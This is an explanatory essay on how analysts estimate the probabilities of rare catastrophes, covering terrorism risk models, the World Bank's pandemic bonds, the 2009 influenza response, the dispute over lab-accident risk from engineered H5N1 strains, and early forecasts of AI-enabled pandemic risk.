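If the government makes the first place completely safe, the model with fixed probabilities gives (0 + 800 + 100) / 3 = 300 expected deaths, so the defence appears to halve the deaths. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would have chosen the first place before and will now choose the second, so deaths fall only from 900 to 800.

Parnell and colleagues recommend models that calculate the attacker's best choice instead of asking experts to guess it. In one such model, the government invests in defences, the attacker responds to the ones it can see, and the government then uses what it has bought to respond to the attack. This would correct the mistake in the example. But the analyst still has to know what the attacker wants, and not every attacker wants to kill as many people as possible. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American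 government on defence, points out in *Rare Events* (2009) that some groups attack mainly to gain status or recruits within their own movement. Many different targets may satisfy them, which makes their choice much harder to predict.

The committee concluded unanimously that the assessment was unsuitable for managing risk and should not be the basis for later assessments. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS replied that it greatly valued the advice and would incorporate whatever was credible and substantiated. Neither side proposed abandoning risk assessment. The committee wanted a better assessment because it thought biodefence decisions needed a credible foundation.

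### How an enactment can be wrong

The Defense Department had asked JASON whether scientific models could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks for which there was little or no historical record. JASON answered that it is "simply not possible" to validate predictive models of rare events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on unvalidated models. Even a correct model would not help, because its users could not know it was correct until the event happened.

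Some people had told JASON that the threat was too urgent for the usual scientific tests. JASON disagreed, because the threat would last a long time and a field that skipped the tests would not make progress. It recommended breaking the problem into smaller pieces that researchers can test. In the storm example, an inspector can check the inventory this week, and engineers can compare the vulnerability curve with the damage after any strong wind. Trials that measure how much an AI system helps people with laboratory work similarly test one piece of a larger problem. Even if every piece passes, the whole model can still be wrong, because the modeller may have left out a connection between the pieces or an event that nobody thought of.

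JASON also distinguished predictive models from "insight models", which help experts to think about a hard problem and can be anything from a sketch on a napkin to a strategic game. It proposed some demanding questions for insight models, including whether the organisers have run the game more than once to see how much the outcome varies, whether the game can produce surprises or its designers built in the outcome they expected, and whether experts make better decisions after it than they would have without it. An exercise that always ends with the lesson "we are not prepared" would do badly on the question about surprises, although it might still reveal practical faults, such as a broken radio.

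Repeating a game does not correct a biased choice of scenario. The sociologist Michael Guggenheim, in his *Introduction* to a collection on disasters and politics, describes research that treats preparedness and risk assessment as ways for politics to produce disasters for its own purposes. An agency that wants money to address a threat can enact it and show how bad it would be. That motive doesn't make the enactment false, but it is a good reason to publish the assumptions so that rivals can rerun it with different ones. Parnell and colleagues complained that the assumptions of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment were not transparent and that it was hard to model alternative scenarios with it.

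There is one way to recover some of the missing frequencies. Seismologists estimate the chance of a great earthquake partly from the many small ones, because the number of earthquakes falls at a regular rate as their size increases. JASON tried the same approach with terrorism. Earlier researchers had fitted a curve to the deaths caused by attacks between 1968 and mid-2006. On that curve, an attack with ten times as many deaths is about 240 times less likely (10^2.38). JASON calculated that the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York in September 2001, which killed 2,749 people, was about 23 per cent over those 38.5 years. The chance of no such attack was then 77 per cent, and if the rate is constant, the chance of one in the next ten years is

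1 − 0.77^(10/38.5) ≈ 7 per cent

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used a more elaborate method and reached a compatible result, an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack of that size since 1968. By these estimates the attack was unlikely, but not extremely so. Analysts in 2000 might have had more reason to expect an attack on that scale than most people supposed, though they could not have learned from the curve where or how it would happen.

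JASON had little confidence in its own figure. The rate of attacks has probably not been constant, and the smooth curve combines attacks with different weapons, each with its own pattern. A nuclear attack might belong to a pattern that has not appeared in the data, in which case we could learn very little about it from thousands of bombings and shootings. The same problem arises with biological attacks that could start a pandemic, because an infection, unlike the damage from a bomb, spreads from one victim to the next. One decade can hardly test the forecast, because ten years without such an attack would have a probability of 93 per cent if JASON was right and 99 per cent if the true chance for the decade was 1 per cent.

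### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Investors have nevertheless risked money on the basis of enacted pandemics. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund to get money quickly to the poorest countries during an outbreak. Part of the fund was insurance. In June 2017 the World Bank (2017) sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds, together with $105 million of swaps, which are contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the fund would receive some or all of the investors' money. Otherwise the investors would get it back in July 2020, having earned interest paid largely by donor governments.

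Only one modelling company, AIR Worldwide, modelled the risk. A World Bank manager quoted in Insurance Journal (2016) called this kind of modelling "the bedrock" of such programmes. AIR's model covered nine pathogens, according to Artemis, a trade publication. A modeller can simulate thousands of years of outbreaks and count how many would trigger a payment. If 944 out of 10,000 do, the probability is 9.44 per cent. Pandemic modellers have to produce more of their frequencies by simulation than storm modellers, who take most of theirs from weather records.

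The terms below come from the World Bank, except for the modelled figures, which Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* reported when the bonds went on sale.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases covered | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
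| Interest on bonds, above the six-month interbank rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Modelled probability of a loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Paid for COVID-19, including swaps | $45.84 million | $150 million |

If the modelled figures are yearly, as is usual for such bonds, investors in Class A earned about 1.8 times their expected loss and those in Class B about 1.4 times. The UK Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) describes these rates as highly attractive. The sale was oversubscribed by 200 per cent. As with the terrorism cover at New Orleans airport, a high price and a capped loss gave investors some protection if the probabilities were wrong.

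An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo exposed a weakness in the contract's conditions. By June 2019 it had killed almost 1,400 people and reached Uganda. Artemis calculated that this many deaths would have cost Class B investors 60 per cent of their money, but the outbreak never met all the other conditions, on cross-border spread and rate of growth. A separate cash fund paid $50 million towards the response. This could have happened even if AIR's model was accurate, because the model estimated the probability that an outbreak would meet the contract's conditions, which even a severe outbreak might not do.

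COVID-19 eventually met the bonds' payout conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, which included at least 250 deaths in eligible countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, growing case numbers, and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. By early March 2020, some bids for Class B bonds were as low as 5 cents on the dollar, so the bidders evidently expected the bonds to lose nearly all their value. But AIR's first calculation, in April, found that cases were not growing fast enough across the eligible countries. Artemis suggests that this may have been because the epidemic was declining in China.

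On 16 April, more than 15 weeks after the World Health Organization first learned of the outbreak, AIR reported that the outbreak had met every condition. The swaps paid $63.34 million on 24 April, and three days later the fund's governing body divided the full $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money reached them by the end of September.

The World Bank points out that its poorest member countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions for a payout. By that measure the money came early, although a country that does little testing will also report few cases. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the insurance paid out almost twice that.

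The payout does not show that AIR's probabilities were accurate. If the yearly probability for Class B was 9.44 per cent, the chance of at least one payout in three years was

1 − (1 − 0.0944)^3 ≈ 26 per cent

The chance of at least one payout in three years would have been 49 per cent if the true yearly probability were 20 per cent, and 9 per cent if it were 3 per cent. One payout in that time is not very surprising on any of these figures.

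The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the whole facility in April 2021. Under the facility's rules, countries could spend the insurance money only on responding to an outbreak that had already reached them, so a country bordering an epidemic could not use it to prepare.

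## Two influenza disputes: the 2009 pandemic and the laboratory-made H5N1 strains

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out only after enough people had died in enough countries. A health minister can't wait for such counts before ordering vaccine, because manufacturers need months to produce it. When a new influenza virus appeared in 2009, many governments ordered vaccine right away, and critics later accused them of wasting money on a mild disease. From late 2011, influenza experts argued about the danger that laboratories preparing for a pandemic might start one by accident. Although both were based on the record of laboratory accidents, two published estimates of this risk differed by a factor of about 40 million.

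### Actuarial and sentinel devices

Lakoff uses the 2009 pandemic to contrast actuarial devices, such as Farr's life table, with sentinel devices. A sentinel device is meant to detect the start of an event that nobody can predict and prompt people to act while they still know little about it. His examples include a Google-funded project that tested African bush meat for new animal viruses, and systems that monitor emergency rooms for unusual numbers of visits.

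A smoke alarm detects smoke but not how big the fire will be, so it helps a family only if they have agreed what to do when it sounds. Lakoff points out that officials likewise have to connect a sentinel device to a plan. In 2009 the plan was the WHO's six-phase pandemic alert system.

In the spring of 2009, dozens of people in Mexico had apparently died of a new H1N1 influenza virus, and reports from the United States indicated that it was spreading fast. Margaret Chan, the WHO's Director-General, declared an international emergency and appointed a committee of influenza experts to advise her. On 29 April the committee voted for phase 5, at which national authorities were supposed to stop preparing and start responding. On 11 June Chan announced phase 6, a full pandemic.

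The WHO's alert phases measured only how far the virus had spread. Its guidance for 2009 defined a pandemic by "sustained community-level outbreaks" in several regions, and the WHO had removed severity from the guidance a few months before the virus appeared. One argument for leaving severity out was that officials can see a virus spreading long before they can tell how deadly it is. But several North American and European governments had signed contracts to buy millions of doses of vaccine once the alert reached a certain phase, so a mild virus could trigger the same orders as one like the 1918 influenza.

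### The missing denominator

The usual measure of severity is the case fatality ratio:

case fatality ratio = deaths / people infected

In the first weeks of an epidemic, doctors can count deaths fairly well, but most people with a cough never take a test. Suppose 50 people have died and laboratories have confirmed 1,000 cases. The ratio of deaths to cases seems to be 5 per cent, but if 100,000 people have caught the virus, it is 0.05 per cent. If 20 million people in a country eventually catch it, the first ratio would mean a million deaths and the second 10,000. The ratio can also be too low at first, because some of the confirmed patients will die later.

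According to Lakoff, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleagues called that summer for surveys of blood samples to show how many people had already had the virus. Lakoff describes this as an attempt to move from vigilance back to risk management. The surveys would have helped, but governments had to place their orders before the results could be available.

The United States spent $1.6 billion on 229 million doses, about $7 each. An official who did not know the fatality ratio could still have made a rough calculation. Suppose the vaccine would save 100,000 lives if the virus proved severe and hardly any if it did not. If the chance of a severe virus was 1 in 20, the order would save 5,000 lives on average, at $320,000 each. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, it would save 100 lives, at $16 million each. The first cost would be low by the standards of most health spending, and the second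 would be hard to defend. The alert phase did not help the official choose between those probabilities.

Vaccine production then ran late. In early autumn Americans criticised their health officials for the shortage, but the complaints faded when the expected wave arrived without a catastrophic number of deaths. In Europe many people stayed away from the vaccination centres because the virus seemed mild. France spent an estimated 500 million euros on a campaign that reached about 10 per cent of its population, or roughly 80 euros per person vaccinated. That winter France, Germany and England tried to renegotiate their contracts and sell their spare doses cheaply to poorer countries.

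### Mortality tables and the review committee

The German epidemiologist Ulrich Keil used mortality statistics to attack the WHO's priorities at a Council of Europe hearing in January 2010. Of the 827,155 people who died in Germany in 2007, he said, about 359,000 died of cardiovascular disease, 217,000 of cancer, 4,968 in traffic accidents, 461 of HIV/AIDS, and none of SARS or avian influenza. A French legislator complained that the vaccination campaign had cost three times as much as cancer care. Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, replied that he would always rather be too prudent than not prudent enough.

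Keil's figures are weak evidence about new diseases. A table of deaths in 1917 would have shown nobody dying of the influenza that killed millions the following year. The figures also show how many people heart disease kills, but not how many of them another 500 million euros would have saved. Still, they were a fair reminder that the money had other uses, and Sarkozy's principle gives no way to decide when prudence has become too expensive.

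Many critics suspected corruption. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that vaccine manufacturers had paid leading influenza experts as consultants, and the Council of Europe suggested in the same week that undeclared conflicts of interest had tainted the WHO's deliberations. Chan set up a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the history of the 1976 swine flu programme. In May 2011 the committee cleared the WHO's experts of overstating the danger. "Reasonable criticism can be based only on what was known at the time", it wrote, and the pandemic's severity had remained very uncertain until well after countries needed to order vaccine.

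The committee was right about the orders. In June 2009 nobody could have shown that the virus would be mild, and a minister who had waited might have faced a much worse inquiry. The critics had a stronger case about decisions made before the virus appeared. Officials knew when they wrote the alert system that influenza pandemics vary enormously in severity. They could have added a provisional severity grade, or negotiated contracts that let them cancel part of an order as evidence came in. The critics were also right to ask who was paying the experts, because an undeclared fee is a fault even if it does not show that the advice was wrong.

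Lakoff thinks the critics mistook a different kind of reasoned action for a lack of objectivity. That seems true of critics who treated the absence of past deaths as proof that the alarm was false. It applies less well to complaints about contracts and fees, because someone who accepted the need for sentinel devices could also have made them.

The average severity also concealed differences between groups, which a single severity grade for the whole world would have missed. The *Review of The Pandemic Perhaps* in *Medical Anthropology Quarterly*, on a book by the anthropologist Carlo Caduff, points out that swine flu did considerably more harm in ethnic minority communities.

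### Why allies split over H5N1

Many of the plans that governments used in 2009 had been made for another virus, the H5N1 bird influenza. It had killed nearly 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between people, and experts disagreed about whether it ever would. Then two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced H5N1 strains that could spread between ferrets, the animals most often used to study how influenza spreads. An American programme for influenza research and surveillance funded both studies, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* explains.

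The dispute over the laboratory-made H5N1 strains divided people who had worked together on pandemic preparedness. In *A fragile assemblage*, Lakoff argues that their shared commitment to preparedness had united them only loosely, because they disagreed about what problem it was meant to solve. The virologists thought the problem was ignorance of what H5N1 could become, and wanted more research to remedy it. Their opponents wanted to reduce the chance of a pandemic and its death toll, and thought this research might increase both.

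A laboratory that makes a dangerous virus in order to study it could release it, whereas most preparations, such as a hospital's generator, can't cause the event they are for. Someone therefore has to compare the danger the laboratory's work adds with the danger it removes. That comparison depends on probability, so planners can't set probability aside here as they do when they say "not if, but when".

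A simple model shows what the comparison requires. Suppose that a laboratory's research, for as long as it continues, would reduce deaths in a natural influenza pandemic by a fraction f. Suppose also that an escaped virus would be about as deadly as a natural one. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century. The research then saves lives on balance if

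f / 30 > p

where p is the yearly probability that the laboratory starts a pandemic. If p is 0.1 per cent, the research has to prevent more than 3 per cent of the deaths in a natural pandemic. If p is 1 in 33 billion, preventing one death in a billion is enough.

Supporters of the research expected f to be substantial, because health agencies could look in wild viruses for the changes found in the ferret strains. The CDC did send teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in viruses there. Opponents thought f was close to zero. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby objected that nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before the pandemic began, so there was no evidence that watching for these changes improved predictions. Some countries had also been stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and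 Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect of the results on policy. They added that funders should compare the research with other uses of the money, since other influenza research might bring similar benefits at almost no risk.

*A Plea for Caution*, written in 2012, argued that the benefits of the research would arrive only if an unlikely natural event occurred, while the risk of an escape was considerable and grew with each laboratory that worked on the virus. This argument depends on how likely an escape is, which researchers soon tried to calculate.

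### Two estimates from the same accident record

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. For the first, they used reports that American laboratories had made to the CDC between 2004 and 2010. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections, and the reports covered about 2,044 laboratory-years:

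4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2 per cent a year

Simple models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance of uncontrolled spread after an escape. A more detailed simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gave roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying the wider range by the yearly chance of an escape gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that one laboratory starts a pandemic.

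They then estimated the deaths from a pandemic. They assumed that it would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's roughly 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had done, and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. This gives between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip, because only something near 20 million fits the next calculation. They multiplied the deaths by their estimated probability of a pandemic and got an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory does this work. They offered the calculation as an illustration for others to challenge.

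Even the infection rate depends on which record one uses. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about every ten years, compared with every 500 years on the CDC figures.

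Fouchier replied in 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same CDC reports but adjusted them for the safeguards in his own laboratory. He concluded that it would cause an infection that spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years. This table compares his calculation with the one by Lipsitch and Inglesby, step by step:

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
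|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | CDC reports |
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he counts fewer than one infection where they counted four | 4 | CDC reports |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Studies of the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Clinical studies |
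| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumed, with some clinical support |
| Quarantine leaves about one contact where there would have been 100 | 100 | Assumed |
| The virus spreads less well among people | 2 | Assumed |
| All steps together | about 39 million | |

Three round numbers in the table (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual safeguards worked, and he regarded his figures as conservative.

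In their *Reply*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs reduce the amount of virus a person passes on by a factor of 5 to 8, whereas Fouchier had used 100. They also accused him of counting some protections twice, because many of the workers in the data behind the original rate had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, and the four infections had occurred despite these measures.

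Fouchier had also mishandled the absence of viral infections. By the rule of three explained earlier, no infections in 70,000 person-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 70,000, but he had used 1 in 70,000 as his limit. The correct limit is not much below the 4 in 70,000 that he was trying to improve on. It would be even higher if the person-years included only people who worked with viruses in such laboratories, but no such count was public. Correcting this mistake and replacing his factor of 100 for infectiousness with 8 reduces the gap between the estimates from 39 million to about 1 million.

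The more serious problem is that most of the safeguards protect only people inside the laboratory. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff had sent infectious material out of a high-containment laboratory without realising how dangerous it was. The people who received it might have had no vaccine, drugs or quarantine. Suppose that only one laboratory infection in 1,000 happens in this way. Using the original infection rate and the upper figure for spread, the yearly chance of a pandemic by this route alone is

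0.002 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0000012

or about once in 830,000 years. That is still reassuring, but it is 40,000 times as often as once in 33 billion years. Fouchier could be right about every safeguard in the table and still be badly wrong about the total, because the rare accident that avoids the safeguards would make up nearly all of the remaining risk.

Fouchier's best argument was that most of the laboratories in the CDC reports were unlike his, so an average over all of them probably overstated the danger of a facility built for this kind of work. He could also point to a decade of similar influenza studies without a recorded infection. But when the comparison is narrowed until it contains no accidents, the remaining record is too short to show that the risk is small, so his estimate depended almost entirely on his assumptions.

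### Ferrets and people

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus would be if it escaped. Fouchier argued that it was adapted to ferrets and would probably spread poorly among people. He also thought the 60 per cent death rate was too high, since doctors rarely test people with mild illness. The total number of infections was again unknown, but this time Lipsitch defended the higher death rate. He and Inglesby replied that there was so far little evidence of many mild H5N1 cases.

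They were more troubled that Fouchier had changed his account of the virus, which in 2011 he had called "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Both the danger of the strains and the possible value of the research for surveillance depend on how well ferret results predict human pandemics, so if the results are a poor guide, the strains are less dangerous but health agencies also learn less from them. Fouchier answered that the ferret experiments could still improve basic understanding of how influenza travels through the air, provided that researchers checked the results before applying them to people. This is a reasonable defence of the science, but a weaker reason to expect it to help in the next pandemic.

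### What Gryphon Scientific could measure

In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for research of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such research is usually called gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities. The pause was to last while the government weighed the risks and benefits, with the help of an independent assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, according to the minutes of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016).

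Gryphon spent eight months on the assessment, and its lead investigator presented the results in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016) describes a chain much like the one Lipsitch and Inglesby had used, from infection to local outbreak to pandemic, but with far more detail at each step. The analysts modelled many kinds of accident and interviewed laboratory workers to learn how often they did particular tasks.

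The presentation reported that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious influenza viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. It also stated that an increase in spread between ferrets cannot be converted into a rate of spread in a human city. This undermines both Fouchier's assumption that the ferret strains would spread at most half as well among people and any assumption that they would spread like an ordinary pandemic virus.

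The assessment compared risks, estimating how much riskier work on a modified virus is than work on the natural one, or how the chance of an infection differs between viruses. For instance, it estimated that work on past pandemic strains under stricter containment was about a tenth as likely to cause a laboratory infection as ordinary work on seasonal influenza. The absolute risk remained unknown because the risk from the seasonal influenza work was itself unknown.

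The government had also asked for a measure of absolute risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that Gryphon could not provide one because too much information was missing. They had found that human error was the largest part of the risk. In one set of accidents, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail and set it off. Yet they could find only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, so they borrowed most of their rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The number of high-containment laboratories in the United States was also unknown.

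Ritterson and Casagrande's finding about human error supports the objection that Fouchier had relied too heavily on equipment and procedures, but it does not confirm Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. Ritterson and Casagrande admit that, without absolute numbers, the question of how much risk is acceptable stayed open and distracted people from the policy decisions. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of individual projects.

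*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless cites Gryphon's report for an absolute figure, a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a pandemic. It then doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to include the rest of the world, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. Readers who see only the final range may not realise that Gryphon's analysts said their data could not support a measure of absolute risk.

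Ritterson and Casagrande wanted to fill the gaps by collecting data. After an airliner crashed near Washington in 1974, investigators discovered that another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Aviation authorities then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame, and the accident rate fell by about two thirds. Aircraft also improved in those years, so the reports may explain only part of the drop. A similar system for laboratories would record the common small errors that sometimes lead to an infection, which could turn part of an incalculable risk into an actuarial one. It would cost perhaps $5 million a year, including research on biosafety.

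Researchers are still working on these estimates. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and 14 laboratories working on modified bird influenza viruses in 2017. If each laboratory had the yearly risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, the chance of them causing at least one pandemic in ten years would be between 1.4 and 13 per cent. It would be less than one in 200 million on Fouchier's figure. Ten years without such a pandemic would be unsurprising on either estimate, so they would do little to settle the dispute.

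### Lakoff's and Caduff's readings

Newspapers often presented the H5N1 dispute as a conflict between scientists who wanted openness and security officials who wanted secrecy. In *The Risks of Preparedness*, Lakoff (2012) doubts that this is the best way to understand it. In a talk with the same title, Lakoff (2014) noticed that the participants were thinking of different publics, either a vulnerable public that needed protection from a pandemic or a threatening public that might misuse knowledge of the virus. A proposal to publish only part of the findings would have addressed the risk of misuse, but not the risk of an infected laboratory worker travelling home by train.

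In *The Semiotics of Security*, Caduff (2012) asks why information itself came to look dangerous. He draws on Foucault's idea that security manages circulation, as in the streets of Nantes. Scientific findings also have to circulate to be useful, and their authors can't control who reads them. In 2005, after American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, officials asked the NSABB to review the article just before publication. The board voted unanimously to publish it, with a note explaining the purpose of the research.

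Caduff also describes a CDC scientist who was studying whether H5N1 could become contagious. She told him in 2007 that she could publish again only if her experiments succeeded, but that success would alarm security officials, perhaps rightly. Fouchier and Kawaoka were in the same position four years later. Caduff's account explains the early argument over publication well, but it is less helpful with the later argument over accidents, where the danger came from the virus itself and a secret experiment would have been just as risky.

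In *The pandemic perhaps*, Caduff (2015) examines how American experts in 2005 framed a devastating influenza pandemic that they warned was fast approaching but that never occurred. The review in *Medical Anthropology Quarterly* connects the laboratory-made virus with this history as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who expect a deadly virus end up making one. This is what worried Lipsitch and Inglesby. But a warning is not mistaken just because nothing has happened yet, and five years after the book appeared, a coronavirus caused a devastating pandemic.

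Reviews meant to catch dangerous research have rarely found any. Rappert (2014), in *Why has not there been more research of concern?*, reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Between 2005 and 2008, the publisher of *Nature* identified 28 of 74,000 biological submissions as open to misuse and rejected none for that reason. These figures could mean that very little research is dangerous, or that reviewers don't recognise it because the rules required them to weigh risks against benefits but gave no method. An American agency had funded both ferret studies, and public argument over whether such work should be done began only after the strains had been made.

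## What the published probabilities of an AI-enabled pandemic rest on

Lipsitch and Inglesby disagreed enormously with Fouchier about laboratory accidents, but both sides could start from the same four recorded infections. Researchers estimating the probability of an AI-enabled pandemic have no such cases. Some ask specialists and skilled forecasters for a single number. Others split the event into stages, estimate the probability of each from whatever evidence they can find, and multiply the probabilities.

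### Counting past attempts

The obvious place to look for a base rate is the history of bioterrorism. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit research group GovAI, draws on several counts, which differ greatly depending on what qualifies as a case:

| What is counted | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | 581 |
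| Those involving biological agents | 130 |
| Those involving biological agents and a person acting alone | 48 |
| Science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic disease if they could, in about 30 years | about 2 |
| Epidemics caused by terrorists | 0 |

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows why it is difficult to choose which past cases to count. It failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and made sarin gas. Its members count as people willing to kill on a large scale, but their attempts do not count as successful biological attacks. Even a successful anthrax attack would not have caused a pandemic, because anthrax does not spread from person to person.

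According to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote an account of a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants also disagreed about whether to count only confirmed use of a biological weapon or to include attempts, suspected cases and people who would have used such a weapon if they had one. Most counted only confirmed use, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions.

Public records also miss plots that the police quietly stopped or the plotters abandoned. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him they thought more than ten people a year intended to use it.

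### Asking 68 people

People can state a probability without any record, as Bayesians point out, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected such probabilities on a larger scale than anyone before it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely it was that human activity would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI had reached various abilities by early 2026. These are some of the results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

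| Supposition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would require developers to keep their most advanced models under their own control and make them resist attempts to bypass their restrictions. They would also require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they were buying. The experts judged that these measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Nobody has measured the effect, and the experts had to assume that the rules applied in all major economies.

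The test result raised the forecast to 1.5 per cent, slightly above the 1.25 per cent forecast if half of non-experts could make a virus. This is odd, because a test is only evidence of what AI might help people do, and one would expect the actual ability to worry experts far more. The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that the experts were reacting more to a general idea of powerful AI than to the particular condition.

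The test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030, but FRI and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Someone who gives a probability of 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent if AI matches the best team must think there is at most a 20 per cent chance (0.3/1.5) of AI doing so, because otherwise that case alone would push the overall figure above 0.3 per cent. Once they learn that AI has matched the team, they should raise their overall figure to 1.5 per cent.

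Forecasters surveyed later gave a much lower figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports another FRI survey, which began no earlier than August 2025. It asked 77 people how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, and the median answer was again 0.3 per cent. The respondents were different, and some may not have known about the test or may have assumed that safeguards would work. Still, the 1.5 per cent figure probably reflects what experts imagined such an AI could do more than what they concluded once it existed.

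The median also does not show how widely the 77 respondents disagreed. A quarter gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability that disease would cause human extinction by 2100 was 1.01 per cent among seven specialists in biological risk and 0.012 per cent among superforecasters. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes, such as a laboratory leak or the use of a biological weapon. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for these routes.

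### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti's model forces that connection. It covers only one kind of event, an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people after a person acting alone, or a very small group, deliberately releases a virus. Expected deaths per year are

people × ability × evasion × intent × spread × deaths

He estimates the first four separately for biologists with a laboratory PhD, for people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" in the table), and for everyone else with enough money.

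| Parameter | PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Counted, then extrapolated |
| Ability to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Judgement |
| Evasion of police and other practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Borrowed reference classes |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | A few cases, borrowed classes and judgement |
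| Spread to at least 10,000 deaths | 20% | 20% | 20% | Judgement |
| Deaths if it spreads | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Counted natural epidemics |

**The number of people** comes closest to Farr's kind of counting. About 2,600 Americans a year receive a relevant PhD. Righetti multiplies this by 16 for earlier years' graduates, by 0.6 for the share who could afford equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world:

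2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 87,000

He rounds this to 100,000 and then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. Only the first number is a count, but the others are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

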